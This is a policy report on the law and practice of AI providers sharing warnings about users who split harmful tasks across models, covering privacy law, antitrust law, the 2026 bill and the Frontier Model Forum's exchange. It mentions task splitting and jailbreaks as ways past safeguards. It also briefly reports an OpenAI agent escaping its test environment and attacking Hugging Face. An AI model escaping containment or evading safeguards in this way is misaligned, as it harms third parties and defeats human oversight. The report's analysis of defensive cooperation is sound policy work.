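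Sharing the text of the conversations will usually fail the necessity test, because B could act on much less information. Chats may also reveal someone's health, religion or politics, and legitimate interests are not enough to justify processing such data. The GDPR does not cover a general description that identifies nobody.

The hashed identifier is the hardest to classify. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an EU agency had replaced people's names with codes before sending their comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. It held that coded data can be personal data for the sender but not for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify anyone. But a warning that contains a hashed email address works only if B can match the hash to a customer, and B can then identify the person, so the hash is personal data for B. The Court added that the sender's duty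 to inform people about the recipients of their data applies whether or not those recipients can identify them.

Another obstacle is *purpose limitation*, which lets a company reuse data only for purposes compatible with the one it was collected for. Users who give an email address to open an account may not expect the company's rivals to receive a version of it. Provider A could say in advance that it shares security warnings, though a vague reference to partners or peers would be weak support. Provider B would normally have to tell the user within a month that it had received the data. It could delay if telling them would seriously impair the purpose of the sharing. That seems plausible for someone planning an attack, but less so for the many biologists the monitor flags by mistake.

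The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Losing access to a chatbot might not qualify, but a developer whose business depends on B's model could lose their livelihood. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a person's score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it. So if B closed accounts because of a risk score from A's software, A might be responsible for the decision. Human review at B would do little to change this if the reviewer saw only the score.

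The same court held in 2023 that Meta could not, in principle, treat helping the police fight crime as its own legitimate interest, because that is not part of its business. A law that required companies to report to the police would supply a different legal basis. The GDPR's preamble does allow companies to report possible crimes in individual cases, which probably covers occasional reports but not a standing programme. National law can be stricter. In the Netherlands, companies generally need a licence from the data-protection authority to share a blacklist containing criminal data.

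Little of European regulators' guidance on AI covers when a provider may warn a competitor about a customer. The European Data Protection Board's opinion of December 2024 is about developing and using AI models, and its draft guidelines of January 2025 explain how to replace names with codes. Both help A to assess a hashed identifier, but neither covers such warnings.

### What looks lawful now

The table gives the likely position under privacy and surveillance law for each thing that A might send.

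| What A sends | To B, about a US user | To a US agency, about a US user | To B, about an EU user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation text | Probably unlawful without consent, unless it protects A's own rights or property | Lawful in an emergency or under a warrant | Very hard to justify |
| Hashed identifier | Probably lawful if no label reveals what the user asked | Lawful with consent, in an emergency, to protect A's rights or property, or under legal process | Possible in serious cases, with notice and proper human review |
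| General description | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful if it identifies nobody |

The warnings that A can send most freely are therefore the least useful for linking the parts of a split task. B can use a description to search its own records, but can't learn from it that one of its customers has already obtained half the answers elsewhere. B could learn that from the hashed identifier. In the United States, companies could probably begin exchanging a short list of these identifiers without a new statute, as long as they kept the government out of the exchange and told their users about it.

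A federal appeals court could settle whether the Stored Communications Act covers AI chats and whether a line in a privacy policy amounts to consent. The Supreme Court would probably have to decide how far *Chatrie* extends beyond location data. Congress could address some of these questions sooner. In *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, Pell and Salgado (2026) propose one warrant rule for all content the government demands, and a definition of processing services meant to suit newer technology.

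Their proposal is about what the government can demand, so it would not let A send the conversations to B. Congress would have to add an exception for warnings between providers. It could copy the existing exception for emergencies but limit it to threats of mass casualties, require B to delete the text after a fixed time, and let a wrongly accused user sue. If Congress also required companies to search for such threats, they could no longer rely on *Rosenow* to defend the searches. Requiring them only to report what they happened to find would be safer. In Europe, a statute that defined the threat and the permitted data would give A a firmer legal basis than legitimate interests, though the Court of Justice could still strike it down if it required companies to monitor everyone's chats.

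## What competition law allows

Privacy law would probably let provider A send provider B a hashed identifier for a suspicious American user. But A and B compete for customers, and competition law limits what rivals may tell each other and what they may agree to do. The main American statute is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that break it can face criminal charges, and businesses and customers they injure can sue for three times their losses.

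### Sharing a warning, refusing a customer, delaying a product

Rivals can restrain trade just by exchanging information. If two petrol stations tell each other every evening what they will charge the next day, neither has much reason to charge less, even if they never agree on a price. In 1969 the US Supreme Court held that cardboard box makers had broken the law in roughly this way, by telling one another on request what they had last charged or quoted a particular customer.

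Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal *per se*, which means that the companies' reasons are no defense and nobody has to prove that the agreement did any damage. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They usually apply this more lenient test to an exchange of information, unless it is part of a price-fixing scheme.

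A warning about a suspicious account should do well under the rule of reason, because it contains nothing about A's prices or plans. Just Security quotes a CNAS list of what companies could usefully share about distillation: account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. None of these would help two companies keep prices high. The risk comes from commercial details added to the warning. If A mentioned that the customer spent $200,000 a month on drug-discovery work, B would learn something about A's business that it had no security reason to know.

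In 1925 the Supreme Court decided a case about a problem much like task splitting. Cement manufacturers let a builder reserve all the cement for a job at a fixed price and pay only for what was delivered. Some builders reserved the full amount from several manufacturers, then took all of it when prices rose and used the surplus elsewhere. Each reservation looked genuine to the manufacturer that accepted it. The manufacturers' trade association collected and circulated details of the reservations, and some manufacturers refused deliveries as a result. The Court saw nothing illegal in sharing information to prevent fraud, and the government had not shown that the manufacturers had agreed to refuse anyone. The case is not a perfect match, because AI companies would mostly be protecting the public instead of themselves, but it supports letting rivals share information about a customer who deceives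 each of them separately.

If A and B went further and agreed that neither would serve anyone the other had flagged, their joint refusal would be what lawyers call a *group boycott*. Companies have often defended boycotts as safety measures. In 1961 the Supreme Court considered a complaint from a company whose gas burner had failed to get an industry association's seal of approval. The company said the association's tests were arbitrary and that gas utilities refused to supply anyone who used the burner. The Court held that such an arrangement would be illegal per se, meaning that the company didn't have to prove harm to competition. Later decisions have mostly reserved this rule for powerful companies that cut a competitor off from something it needs.

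Somebody trying to make a weapon is not provider A's competitor, so a court would probably judge a joint ban on that person under the rule of reason. But a start-up that has built its product on A's model may well compete with A, and a joint ban based on a false alarm could destroy it. It would be safer for A to warn provider B and let B decide for itself, as governments do when they tell each other which exports they have refused.

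Distillation raises a harder competition-law problem. The suspect is usually another AI developer, so companies that jointly cut it off are excluding a rival. Their lawyers have more reason to worry about that than about a warning that somebody seems to be assembling a weapon.

A joint delay is riskier still. If the three leading companies agreed to hold back their next models for three months, every customer would have to wait, and none of the three would fear losing business to the others. Just Security says such an agreement could resemble a restriction on output and might be illegal per se. A safety motive may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, because competitors may not defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

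### The precedent for cyberattacks

Companies once had similar worries about warning each other of cyberattacks. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, acknowledged that lawyers had advised some companies against sharing such warnings. According to Just Security, the two agencies said that competition law was not, and should not be, an obstacle to legitimate sharing. They reasoned that information about cyber threats is usually very technical and quite unlike information about prices or business plans.

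The statement covered only what the two agencies would do, so it couldn't stop a state or a private plaintiff from suing. Congress therefore passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015. Its main section, the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the government "notwithstanding any other provision of law". That phrase overrides privacy statutes as well as competition law. Before sharing, a company must remove any information it knows to be personal and not directly related to the threat. Under a separate exemption, exchanging indicators or helping another company deal with a threat does not violate competition law. Price-fixing and dividing up markets remain illegal.

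Whether the Act covers the misuse of an AI model depends on what the user is trying to attack. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) describe a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. Suppose a user divides the work of breaking into a hospital's network between A and B. The network is an information system, so if A has evidence of the plan, the Act could well cover its warning. If the user is dividing up work on a biological weapon, the targets are people rather than information systems, and the Act probably doesn't apply, however dangerous the project is.

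The Act's definition of an indicator includes "a method of defeating a security control", but it defines security controls as measures that protect information systems and their contents. A biology filter protects the public, so splitting a task to avoid one seems to fall outside the definition. The Act also excludes actions that only break a consumer service's terms. Even a split hacking task may be hard to fit under the definition, because an indicator must be information necessary to describe or identify a threat, and one harmless-looking question may not identify anything.

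Just Security concludes that the Act does not cover the current risks from AI. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) says only that the Act does not specifically address AI. But Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange warnings, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he could make a good argument that the definitions cover much of what AI companies need. He also wanted Congress to add distillation to them. These interpretations help little with biology, where the main obstacle is the Act's focus on computer systems.

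### Whether the 2015 Act is still in force

Congress originally passed the Act for ten years, but by early December 2026 it was in force only on a short extension. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), which takes its dates from official guidance, the protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. A later extension lasted until the end of September, and another moved the expiry date to 11 December. Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026) reports that on 8 December the House introduced a spending bill that would extend the Act until 19 March.

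A longer renewal has support in both parties. In *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries have asked for protection until 2035. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has refused to allow a long renewal unless it also bans federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, and Matishak expects Maggie Hassan, who has co-sponsored a ten-year renewal, to lead the committee.

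The lapses seem to have done limited damage. Companies could still share information, and what they had shared before a lapse stayed protected. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) suggested that companies consult the 2014 statement in the meantime. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. AI companies that want to set up an exchange would be among those new organisations.

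### What AI companies say they avoid discussing

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines did not mention AI, but they gave a company's lawyers some idea of what the government would tolerate. The agencies withdrew them in late 2024. They have since asked for comments on a replacement, and several research groups urged them to include AI security. A company can ask either agency about a particular plan, but an answer often takes months, and by then a suspicious user may have all the information they wanted.

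Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified that competition law had made the Forum's members cautious about discussing even how to identify distillation, and had kept them from discussing how to counter it at all. This distinction roughly matches the law, since describing a pattern is much safer legally than agreeing on a response to it.

Meserole's testimony is better evidence that companies are nervous than that the law forbids what they want to do. He speaks for an organisation whose members would benefit from an exemption. The Just Security article that reports his testimony comes from the Law Reform Institute, which drafted an earlier proposal and advised the sponsors of the current bill. The article cites no case in which anyone sued a company for passing on a security warning, and it concedes that rivalry may also discourage cooperation. OpenAI did tell Anthropic about a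 repeat offender, and the Forum's members have agreed to share some information about distillation. Fear of lawsuits seems to have discouraged occasional tips less than it has discouraged routine contact between researchers at different companies.

### The bill of July 2026

On 23 July Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a bill modelled on the 2015 Act. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six risks that companies could work on together:

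- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- theft, distillation or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- AI that people can no longer properly oversee or switch off
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
- unauthorised access that creates one of them or benefits one of the four countries

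A warning that someone is splitting a weapon project across providers would clearly qualify, which is an improvement on the 2015 Act. A warning about a dating scam or fake political posts would qualify only if the case also involved one of the listed risks.

The bill would let companies exchange information or help each other without telling the government. Before agreeing to delay or limit a model's release or use, they would have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction. The department would have to keep the notice secret. The bill requires no approval and sets no waiting period, so the companies could apparently put the restriction into effect as soon as they had sent the notice.

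In either case, the exemption is only a defence in court. The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of what they did had any other purpose. A company that received information would also need internal controls to prevent its use for anything else. If B's security team passed A's warning to its sales staff, for example, B could lose its protection. The government could seek an injunction against companies that failed to prove their case, or against companies that acted in good faith if their plan was likely to increase the overall risk.

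*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026), the sponsors' summary of the bill, lists boycotts among the things that would stay illegal. The bill itself is less clear, because its sentence on boycotts applies to the part about sharing information, not to the part about agreed limits. Companies might argue that a joint decision to cut off a customer is a "limit" on the use of AI, and that they may make it if they notify the department first. Congress should settle this in the bill's text, because a shared blacklist is what wrongly suspected users have most reason to fear.

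The bill also leaves privacy law in force. It exempts companies only from competition law, whereas the 2015 Act overrides other laws when companies share cyber indicators. Provider A still could not send Provider B a user's conversations unless an exception to the Stored Communications Act applied.

Supporters tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In June Latta offered one version, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would have required companies to notify both the FTC and the Justice Department before a coordinated delay, and either agency could have sought an injunction. The July bill gives the FTC no role. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation,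 but Congress was still negotiating that legislation in November. The separate House bill went to the Judiciary Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, and FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), listed no later action in late August. Neither chamber appears to have voted on it since.

### The critics

Most public criticism has been about slowing AI down. The companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called this request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep smaller rivals out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits to development (Law360, *FTC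 Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao, who called the request a ruse, were also writing about the pace of development. They propose a different way to organise safety talks until Washington has better leadership.

These critics have a good point about joint delays, because the companies that would agree to one are already ahead, and a delay could protect their lead or save them money. Sharing a warning that a particular account looks dangerous gives them no comparable advantage.

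The suspicion does extend to some kinds of sharing. A large company could tell a start-up's other suppliers that the start-up's heavy but legitimate use of its model is distillation. Each supplier might then drop the start-up, even without an agreement to do so. Just Security notes that the Forum's members include no start-ups or smaller companies, nor SpaceX's AI business. An exchange open to all providers, with a written reason for each warning and a quick way to challenge it, would be harder to misuse this way.

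Other critics think existing law is good enough. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked unnamed competition lawyers and economists whether AI companies need special protection to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One said that industries have often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another feared that Congress would write rules that technology would soon make obsolete.

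The respondents were answering a question about joint delays, but their main argument applies even better to warnings. If ordinary law can handle an agreement to delay a product, it can handle a message about a suspicious account. An official statement like the one in 2014 might then be enough to get companies to share warnings, and the agencies could issue it without waiting for Congress. Just Security also calls for such guidance, but argues that it would not bind private plaintiffs or state courts, and that Congress had to legislate after the 2014 statement anyway. It also acknowledges that the 2015 Act may have changed little about what competition law permitted, and says the Act mainly made companies more certain of their legal position.

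Congress could meet both sides' main concerns by passing the bill's provisions on sharing information without those on delays. That would give companies the certainty they say they lack and remove the power critics object to most.

### The European Union

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also bans agreements between companies that restrict competition. Like American law, it treats some agreements as harmful by their nature and examines the effects of the rest. Companies can defend a restriction by proving that it brings benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, and that the restriction is necessary and does not eliminate competition. They normally have to judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, although the European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions. The EU has no general counterpart to the exemption in the 2015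 Act.

The most useful European precedent is a 2006 Court of Justice ruling on a register of borrowers' credit records shared by Spanish lenders. The court held that such a register does not in principle restrict competition, provided that the market is not highly concentrated, lenders cannot learn from the register which of their rivals had dealt with the borrower, and every lender has access on equal terms. AI companies could meet the last two conditions by sending warnings through a central body that removes the sender's name and admits small providers. The first condition would be harder to meet because only a few companies run the most capable models. An exchange that did not meet it would not automatically be illegal, but the companies would need to examine its effects more closely and might have to rely on the defence.

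## What AI companies share with one another now

Six of the largest American AI companies already exchange some information about misuse under a formal agreement, while Congress debates an exemption from competition law. Three of the six also work together against distillation. The US government has announced its own channels, but most are still plans or don't cover suspicious users.

### The agreement of March 2025

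OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and one of its first tasks was to set up trusted ways of sharing information about AI risks. It started by briefing researchers at one company on what another had published, such as jailbreaks that Anthropic had found and OpenAI's reports on misuse. Meanwhile, the members' experts and lawyers spent about a year deciding what else the companies could share. In March 2025 the Forum announced that every member had signed a voluntary agreement to share information (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*).

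The six companies in the pilot are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A policy brief from May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), lists what they can share:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and other ways of getting past a model's safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including who might be responsible
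- "capabilities of concern", meaning things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping somebody develop a biological weapon

A company may use the information it receives only for nine listed purposes, all concerning safety and security. If Amazon tells Microsoft about a new jailbreak, Microsoft may test its own models against it, train them on artificial examples to resist it, or adjust its monitoring. It may also build profiles of the people behind an attack, but it may not use the information to advertise its models as safer than Amazon's. The list does not mention closing a customer's account, though a company that found a suspicious account this way could presumably still close it under its own terms.

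All other AI companies are outside the pilot, including SpaceX, which makes Grok, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. In February 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing with other leading AI companies, but its director, Meserole (2026), still listed the same six members when he testified to Congress in June. If a person splits a task between Claude and DeepSeek, the exchange can't link the requests, because DeepSeek doesn't take part.

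### What the first year produced

In a February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum said its members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety procedures. In a May brief, the Forum called the first year's results "promising" and credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". That brief is the latest update listed in the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

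The Forum appears to have published no figures on how many warnings the companies sent, how many led another company to a suspicious account, or how many were wrong. It has good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, but a count of warnings would hardly help an attacker. Without that count, outsiders can't tell how often the six companies use the exchange. Anthropic itself disclosed the OpenAI tip that led to the Kenyan case, one of the few public examples of a warning that worked.

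The Forum has also used the exchange to write guidance on "dual-use prompts" in biology and cybersecurity, along with sets of test data. This is the closest it has come to addressing the problem of harmless requests. If all six companies refused the same questions, nobody could get a refused question answered by taking it to another of the six, as the platform for virologists did. But guidance on how to answer a single prompt improves only per-request safeguards, which don't stop someone from combining the answers to a dozen questions that every company is willing to answer.

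### How far the agreement reaches

The Forum's public documents describe the agreement but don't reproduce its text, so outsiders have to judge its scope from the definitions. Those definitions clearly cover task splitting as a method. If Google's researchers found that a particular way of dividing up questions defeated their filters, that would count as a vulnerability, and Google could warn the other five companies.

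The agreement probably also covers a person whom one company has already caught. If OpenAI banned a user after concluding that they had divided up a weapons project to avoid its filters, it could reasonably describe them as a threat actor. The fit isn't perfect, because the Forum defines threats as attempts to get into AI models or manipulate them, and a paying customer who asks ordinary questions has arguably done neither, even if they endanger other people. But the Forum's first category includes attempts "to bypass model safeguards", which could cover the case. Privacy law would still stop OpenAI from sending the conversations.

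Current sharing between AI companies doesn't appear to cover a series of harmless requests from someone no company suspects yet. A question about growing cells is not a flaw in a model, an attack on it or a dangerous capability, and neither are four such questions from the same account. Yet companies would have to compare records at this stage if each had received too few requests to become suspicious on its own.

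The Forum deliberately chose a narrow scope. It wants recipients to be able to act on warnings, and it cautions that a vague mandate produces "low-value noise", meaning information without context or clear relevance to the recipient's decisions. Most fragments of a split task would look like noise to the company that received them. However, the Forum thinks voluntary sharing suits weak warning signs better than compulsory incident reporting does. It could therefore extend the agreement to suspicious patterns without changing its general approach, if its members could agree on which patterns matter.

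### Why distillation is easier to spot

On 6 April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms of service. They also planned to report Chinese efforts publicly, according to FDD. The firms they named were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to AESOP Academy (2026). The Forum's May brief, published five weeks later, does not mention distillation. None of the three companies appears to have published how many accounts the arrangement has helped them find.

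Distillation suits this kind of cooperation because it produces enough traffic for one company to notice the campaign in its own records and then ask its rivals whether they have seen the same people. Anthropic traced about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to Chinese developers, and those accounts averaged nearly 700 exchanges each. Someone who splits a harmful task might send each company only four questions, which may be too few for any of them to notice.

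A large campaign also has more chances to make a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it uses 50 payment cards at one company, and that each card has a 10 per cent chance of also turning up at a second company. If those chances are independent, the probability that the two companies have at least one card in common is

$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 0.995$$

If somebody splits a task among several companies but uses the same card with each, there is a 10 per cent chance of a match. Even then, the companies would find it only if one of them had a reason to put the card on its list, and four ordinary questions would not be a reason to do so.

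Mistakes also do less damage to the investigation of a large campaign. If a company wrongly includes a few dozen accounts among 24,000, it can still be confident that the campaign exists, though the owners of those accounts may be harmed. When a task is split between providers, the whole case against an innocent person can rest on one wrong match between two accounts.

The April arrangement is good evidence that fierce rivals will share some information when copying threatens all their businesses. It doesn't show that they could identify a person who asks each of them a few harmless questions, and nobody has shown that the arrangement has reduced distillation.

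### What the government has set up

Industries such as water, finance and health care have *information sharing and analysis centres*, which collect companies' warnings about cyberattacks and pass them on. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI centre led by the Department of Homeland Security. It would be the first for a technology rather than an industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, told reporters that a draft memo was still going through the agencies and that he did not know when it would be finished. He also wanted to avoid duplicating what companies were already doing, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. The centre does not appear to have opened.

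Such a body could in principle collect hashed identifiers from every provider. But officials have talked about using it to address phishing, malware and weaknesses in AI models. That would leave out most of what concerns Hersman, who wants her proposed centre to begin with biology.

The White House has made more progress with software flaws. Trump's executive order of 2 June established a voluntary partnership between the government, AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure to find and fix these flaws, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The order also provided for an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). In July the administration set up a coordination group so that AI developers and essential services could tell each other about flaws they had found and avoid duplicating work. The group includes developers of open-source models,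 according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), although Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, did not name them.

That could bring in companies the Forum leaves out, but the group exchanges information about software, not about the people using AI models. A hospital that learns of a flaw can install a repair even if nobody knows who might have exploited it. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that society should protect the targets. It also means the group would have no obvious use for a report that a customer had asked about cell culture.

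In October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society (Geller, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026). CISA, which was expected to help build the AI sharing centre, had no visible part in it by early November (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

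The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That period ends in mid-February 2027. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, has the job of building a system through which AI companies would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that at a meeting on 12 November he described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information. The task force discussed these standards but had adopted no rule (EconoTimes, 2026, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*).

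Much of the pressure for these reports comes from the AI companies' own failures. Over the summer an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and companies disclosed several other breakouts weeks or months late. A company can report an escaped agent once it knows about the escape, but when somebody splits a harmful task among providers, every answer may be one that the company meant to give, so it has no incident to report. The task force has also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers that will cover biosecurity and dual-use applications, and this may bear more directly on split tasks.

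Michael's system would send companies' warnings to the government, so provider B would learn from provider A's report only if officials passed it on. The system could also make companies share less with each other. The Forum expects them to hold back if joining an exchange can trigger a duty to report to regulators. An accord that six AI companies signed with Trump in September would not get warnings from one provider to another. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

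### The exchange proposed in August

On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations associated with the chipmaker Nvidia, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Companies would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, study them together and publish advice for others (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). The same rules would apply to open and closed models, and no single company could control the findings. The alliance announced SAFE as a draft and invited others to help write the guidelines.

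Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted by Muncaster, expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable. If an AI agent tests a boundary and fails to get through, the company running it has little reason to tell anyone, even though others with similar agents could learn from the attempt. Task splitting would produce few such reports, because someone who asks only harmless questions has not visibly tried and failed to do anything.

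The alliance also wants SAFE to publish detection rules, which would help small providers that can't afford their own weapons specialists. Publishing works for rules that detect a misbehaving agent, but companies would have to limit who can see rules for recognising dangerous combinations of facts. That limit is easier to keep among the Forum's six members than in an open community.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would operate without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027. It is modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A standards body could require its members to monitor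 accounts over time, which would be useful even if the body never passed on a warning.

### What detecting a split task would need

Suppose a harmful project requires four pieces of information, and somebody gets two from provider A, one from provider B and one from provider C. Each company uses a checklist like Magnet's and reviews any customer who has obtained three pieces from it. None of them reviews this person, so none has a threat actor to report under the Forum's agreement.

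To find the person, the companies would have to share partial results about customers they don't yet suspect, along with something that identifies the same customer at each company. No existing exchange is publicly known to do this, and it would involve a great many innocent people. If each of four pieces is obtained by 1 per cent of provider A's 10 million customers, and obtaining one piece is unrelated to obtaining another, provider A would be telling its rivals about the roughly 394,000 customers who had obtained at least one.

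Provider A could instead share only the customers who had obtained at least two pieces, which would shorten the list to about 5,900. Provider B could check those people against its own records and find the third piece. The list would be much longer if many customers had related interests. If they included the 50,000 students from the earlier example, each with a 30 per cent chance of asking about any one piece, more than 17,000 of the students would be on it. And a person who got one piece from each of four companies would not be on any company's list.

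## What signal sharing achieved in banking, child protection and gene synthesis

Banks, social media companies and makers of synthetic DNA face much the same problem as AI companies, because one person can spread an activity across several competitors so that each company sees only part of it. American law has let banks warn each other about suspicious customers for more than twenty years. Social media companies have run their own signal-sharing program since 2023, and a bill in Congress would require DNA suppliers to join one.

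In nearly all of these arrangements, a company shares information about somebody it already suspects. The exception was a group of Dutch banks that pooled data on ordinary payments to find suspects. This pooling is the closest precedent for detecting harmful tasks split across AI providers, but the banks gave it up because of European law.

### American banks

Suppose a retired man sends $40,000 from his bank to a builder he met online, whose account is at another bank. The first bank knows that he has never made such a large payment. The second knows that the builder opened the account last week and withdraws money as soon as it arrives. Neither fact proves much alone, but a phone call between the two banks might stop a scam.

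Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 gives banks a *safe harbour*, or protection from liability, when they share information with one another to identify possible money laundering or terrorism, according to FinCEN's *Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)*. FinCEN is the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity. Sharing is voluntary, but a bank must register with FinCEN first.

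In June 2026 FinCEN, part of the U.S. Department of the Treasury, told banks that the safe harbour also covers suspected fraud. Banks may share, for example, internet addresses, surveillance footage and signs that several accounts have similar identifying details. A bank may warn another bank even if it has no reason to think the suspect is a customer there, and the recipient may use the warning to decide whether to open an account (McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)*). An AI company would need the same freedom, since it seldom knows where a banned user will go next.

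Banks are using the law more. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts more than 65,480 suspicion reports that mentioned sharing under section 314(b), or 1.4 per cent of the 4.8 million that financial institutions filed. Its *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024) counts about 26,400, or 0.6 per cent, although slightly more institutions were registered then. Only about 80 of the 2025 reports concerned terrorism. These figures measure how often banks mentioned shared information, but not how often that information was correct or led to a conviction.

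This legal protection is uncertain. The lawyer Daniel Stipano told American Banker in *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* that no court has tested the safe harbour, and that customers can still sue if they think a bank wrongly disclosed their information. He added that the statute mentions money laundering and terrorism but not fraud, so a judge might disagree with FinCEN's reading. Banks want Congress to add fraud to the statute. AI companies that relied on official guidance about competition law would face similar uncertainty.

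Banking also offers some evidence on whether a duty to report would overwhelm the police, as CIGI feared. Besides the suspicion reports, businesses filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions in fiscal 2025. Nobody could investigate every report, so officials search them, and FinCEN counted more than 63.9 million searches that year. The tax authority's criminal investigators say that 11.7 per cent of the investigations they opened began with a filing. The main suspect appeared in at least one filing in 88.6 per cent of all the investigations they opened. The reports therefore seem to help investigators more with people they have already noticed than with finding new suspects.

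Section 314(a) of the same law lets police agencies ask banks, through FinCEN, to search for accounts belonging to people the agencies reasonably suspect of terrorism or money laundering. In fiscal 2025 the agencies made 1,065 requests about 6,883 suspects and received 64,259 positive responses, about nine for each suspect. A search by name can work this well because banks have to check who their customers are, whereas AI users can often sign up under invented names.

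### Singapore's COSMIC platform

Singapore has a smaller and more closely controlled exchange called COSMIC. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates the country's banks, developed it with six large banks and launched it in April 2024. A 2023 statute sets out when and how the banks may share information about a customer, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023*.

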